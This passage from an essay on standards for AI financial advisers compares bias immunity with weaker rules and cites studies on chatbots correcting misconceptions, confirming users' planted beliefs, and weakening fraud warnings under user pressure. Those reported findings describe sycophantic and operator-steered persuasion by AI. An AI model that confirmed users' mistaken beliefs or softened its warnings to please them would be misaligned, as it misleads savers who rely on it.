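For most people, a professional isn't a realistic alternative to a chatbot. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes human advice as costly, biased and skewed toward the wealthy. Some people who could afford an adviser also withhold relevant facts. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* (Zaino) reports on research by Eric So, a finance professor at MIT, and two colleagues. Participants were less willing to tell an adviser about money trouble caused by frivolous spending than about trouble caused by a medical emergency. They were more willing to admit embarrassing mistakes to an AI than to a human, even though they thought human advisers were more competent.

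Someone with no adviser misses out on gains while waiting for an unbiased one. Suppose a saver with a risk aversion (γ) of 3 keeps everything in cash but would follow an AI adviser's recommendation. By the Merton formula, moving to the best equity share for her, 41%, is worth 0.82% a year. If the adviser recommends a share 10 percentage points too low, she loses 0.05 percentage points of that annual gain. Keeping the adviser off the market for one year while its developer removes the bias would therefore cost her about as much as 17 years of the biased advice.

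The calculation depends on her doing nothing in the meantime. If she would otherwise have used a cheap default retirement fund, the delay would cost her very little, and a badly biased adviser could leave her worse off than no adviser.

### What a certificate could cover

Immunity also requires someone to certify that a model does no harm. Whether an answer such as "40% in stocks" is harmful depends on the client, so no evaluator can certify it without considering the client.

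A defender of the demand can ask evaluators to certify the procedure instead. A model would pass if it asked for the relevant facts and turned them into suitable advice, whatever the client's goals. This version of the demand is better but much harder to test. Given what Ross and Lo found about the weight of the client's answer about risk, the evaluator would have to vary every important fact about the client. The evaluator would also have to decide what the right response is, and experts disagree about that.

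The certificate might not hold in real conversations either. When Maier, Wong and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation with people, it suggested giving £37 on average. An evaluator who tested only direct questions would have certified the chatbot on behaviour that differs from what users get.

No finite test can show that a bias is exactly zero. If a model's answers vary as much as GPT-5.2's retirement advice did, an evaluator would need about 160 answers to measure the bias to within 1 point, and about 16,000 to measure it to within a tenth of a point. The evaluator would need that many for each kind of client and each new version of the model.

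### Correcting the user's mistakes

An AI adviser with no bias of its own can still fail a user who already holds a mistaken belief. Ross, So and Lo (2026) studied this problem in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*. They ran three pre-registered experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Their paper shares two authors with the one that called for immunity.

Participants rated how much they agreed with ten common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that they were misconceptions. These included the belief that past performance predicts future returns, and errors about diversification and fund costs. Such beliefs can lead people to sell in a panic or avoid stocks altogether. Each participant then explained why they held their strongest misconception. GPT-4o, which was prompted to act as a financial expert and given finance professors'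 reasoning, tried to change their mind.

In the first experiment, with 239 people in the final sample, participants also discussed a neutral statement with no right answer. Their belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in the neutral statement, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly they had believed each one beforehand. The correction was still detectable ten days later among those who came back. People moved, on average, to the middle of the scale, where they doubted the misconception but did not reject it.

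The second experiment tested whether the chatbot had to be trying to correct people. The table compares four groups totaling 721 people. "More convinced" means moving at least 5 points toward the misconception.

| What people did | Average change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | no detectable change | 19.6% |
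| Discussed the belief with a chatbot that had no aim of correcting it | no detectable change | 27.6% |
| Talked to a chatbot that aimed to correct it | 49 points lower | no detectable increase |

The chatbot with no goal of correcting people did not change their average confidence in their mistake, but it made more of them surer of it, so others must have become less sure. An evaluator who measured only the average change would have judged this chatbot harmless.

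The 49-point estimate may be somewhat too high. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so part of its advantage may come from talking for longer. The researchers also dropped people who wrote too few relevant messages, but only from that chatbot's group, which left 76% of the group. If none of the people they dropped had changed their minds, the effect would be about 37 points, which is still large.

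GPT-4o's tendency to agree with some of the misconceptions may explain why it didn't object to them unprompted. When the researchers asked it to rate each of the ten misconceptions five times, it agreed with several on average, and its ratings of some varied between agreement and disagreement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well reject the misconceptions more consistently.

The third experiment varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments matched to the participant's level of financial knowledge lowered belief by 54 points, and simpler ones by only about 26. People found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot that made them less competent. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones. The exclusions were uneven here too, and only 44% of the matched group remained, compared with 80% of the group that got simpler arguments,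 so the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

All three experiments measured what people said they believed, not whether they then invested differently. The results still count against treating neutrality as the ideal, because the helpful chatbot was deliberately one-sided. It argued against some of the beliefs that the Canadian advisers sincerely held. But a chatbot was also persuasive when an operator asked it to sell the worse index fund.

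### Confirming what the user wants to hear

*The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) measured investment choices in an experiment with 374 people and real payments. LeCompte reports in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* that participants first chose between an ordinary stock fund, a matched fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the names of the options. They then reconsidered with a search engine, a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or no help. People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested than the other two groups. The results suggest that investing seemed easier to them and that they felt more confident in their choices.

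That benefits the many savers who hold no stocks and should hold some. But the researchers had also planted beliefs in participants, and the chatbot let them confirm and strengthen those beliefs. Damm and colleagues note that this can happen even when the chatbot isn't biased, because users can phrase their questions to get the answer they want. Testing the model with neutral questions would miss this harm.

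Models don't confirm everything, however. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested seven models on twelve investments, ranging from an index fund to outright frauds such as a scheme promising 40% a year with no volatility. The investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the strength of each warning from 0 to 5. For the frauds, the average was 4.57 with a neutral investor and 4.64 with an enthusiastic one, so enthusiasm didn't soften the warnings.

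None of the seven models endorsed a fraud in its first answer, while 13 to 14% of 1,201 American adults who played the adviser did. The adults were lay people who classified their own answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals.

The models differed more when the investor kept pushing. After one more message, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. An instruction to maximise the user's satisfaction weakened the first warnings by 0.44 points but never removed them.

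GPT-4o warned reliably about frauds in Powdthavee's study, yet a chatbot running on GPT-4o left many people more confident in their misconceptions. The most likely reason is that a scheme promising 40% without risk is an obvious fraud, while "this fund has done well for years" sounds reasonable. Powdthavee found some support for this, since the first warnings were weaker for less obvious frauds, although pressure didn't weaken those warnings any faster. The models were also reluctant to recommend sound investments, which could leave a nervous saver in cash. They endorsed the legitimate, low-risk funds 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human participants, despite giving almost no warnings about them.

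### No dominated advice

A ban on dominated advice is the easiest to apply of the standards weaker than immunity. It forbids the adviser from recommending a product when another one available to the client is better in every outcome. To count how often an adviser does this, an evaluator would need to know which products are available, their charges, and any facts that affect which one is cheaper, such as how much the client pays in each month.

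An adviser that passes every test may still be biased. If it makes no dominated recommendations in n independent tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the adviser could still be making dominated recommendations to as many as 1,000 of every million people who ask.

This standard would allow most of the biases in the earlier sections. It would allow an adviser that recommends 40% in stocks to everyone, puts women 1.8 points lower than men, or cuts an unemployed client's spending in half. It would also allow most of the Canadian advisers' expensive funds, because a fund that tries to beat the market sometimes does.

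A defender of immunity can point out that the ban is strictest where users need it least. A careful saver can catch a dominated fund by comparing charges, but nobody can detect a tilted equity share from their own returns, even over a lifetime. This is a fair reply, but in the fund experiment few people caught even the dominated fund once a chatbot had recommended it.

### Less harm than the user's alternative

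A comparative standard would allow an AI adviser if it leaves users better off than they would realistically be without it. To apply this standard, an evaluator must find out what users would do otherwise, how closely they would follow the AI's advice, and how much harm each option would cause, judged by the users' own goals.

Suppose an AI adviser puts a saver with a γ of 3 at an equity share 20 points too low, which costs 0.19% a year. If the saver follows the advice and its funds charge nothing, the verdict depends on the alternative:

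| What the saver would do otherwise | Yearly loss | Is the AI adviser better? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in cash | 0.82% | yes |
| Pay 1% a year to a human adviser who gets the share right | 1.00% | yes |
| Use a default fund with the right share that charges 0.10% | 0.10% | no |

The evidence also depends on whom the models are compared with. They beat lay people at spotting fraud, and simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that AI advice, if followed, would move most people closer to life-cycle theory than their present habits do. The comparison with professionals is less clear. The King's Business School study compared 190 professionals with nine AI services, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*. The human advisers' fees erased much of their advantage over the more cautious AI portfolios. If £100,000 grows at 6% a year, a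 yearly fee of 1% takes about £55,000 over 20 years, more than the £42,000 that AI's caution might cost.

The comparative standard permits any bias smaller than the alternative's. A bank's chatbot could meet it while steering every customer into a fund that costs an extra 0.5% a year, as long as the fund still beat cash. People with the worst alternatives would get the least protection, since almost any advice is better than none. The standard would also permit the gaps of 4 to 6% in wealth at 60 that Choukhmane and colleagues found between groups, because both groups ended up far richer than most people do now.

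Those who say an adviser must be free of bias can best reply that a saver's alternatives include the same chatbot with better instructions, which can cost almost nothing. The "academic" prompt removed GPT-5.2's excessive patience, so a bank that leaves out such a prompt is doing avoidable harm, even if its customers used to do worse. If advisers are compared with the best available AI adviser, the standard rises with every improvement. But every adviser except the best would then fail, including many that help people who would otherwise have no advice.

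### A limit for named groups

A regulator could instead set a maximum level of harm and require an AI adviser to stay below it for each group on a list, such as women, people over 60 or people who have just lost a job. The evaluator would need an agreed way to calculate harm, a sample of realistic clients from every group, and enough repeated answers to show that the harm is below the limit rather than merely undetected.

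With the Merton formula, a limit of L a year allows an error in the equity share of

d = √(2L / (γσ²))

If L is 0.1%, the permitted error is about 20 points for a client with a γ of 1.5, 14 points for a γ of 3 and 9 points for a γ of 8. This makes the limit stricter for cautious clients, which seems right because the same error in equity share costs them more.

The choice of groups matters as much as the limit. The warning about unreliable answers that Bakshi and colleagues tested might look harmless when averaged across all clients. But a client who would do best with 4% in stocks loses the equivalent of about 1.6% a year with 22% in stocks, which is sixteen times the limit. An evaluator would find that harm only if people who refuse all risk were one of the groups checked.

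Testing for bias across more groups produces more false alarms. Two genders, three age bands, three levels of wealth and four answers about risk make 72 groups. At the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased adviser could fail in three or four of them by chance. Any list of groups will also miss some people, such as a self-employed builder with a tax bill due in ten months.

The standard also permits small biases that affect many people. A gap of 1.8 percentage points between men's and women's equity shares costs a woman with a γ of 3 less than 0.002% a year if her share was otherwise right, which is well within the limit. A defender of immunity can object that developers will treat a limit on harm as permission to cause harm up to that limit. If a developer knows that its model gives women a lower equity share for no good reason, being within the limit is a poor reason not to fix it.

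That objection supports a duty to fix known faults, which a regulator could add to the limit, but it doesn't justify requiring zero bias. Because no test can measure bias exactly, anyone who certified a model as immune would have to decide how much undetected bias to accept, and for which clients. Immunity would then also be a limit for named groups, set very low and probably by whoever designed the test. A developer that wants to release its model has an interest in a lenient test, so a regulator should set the limit and publish it.
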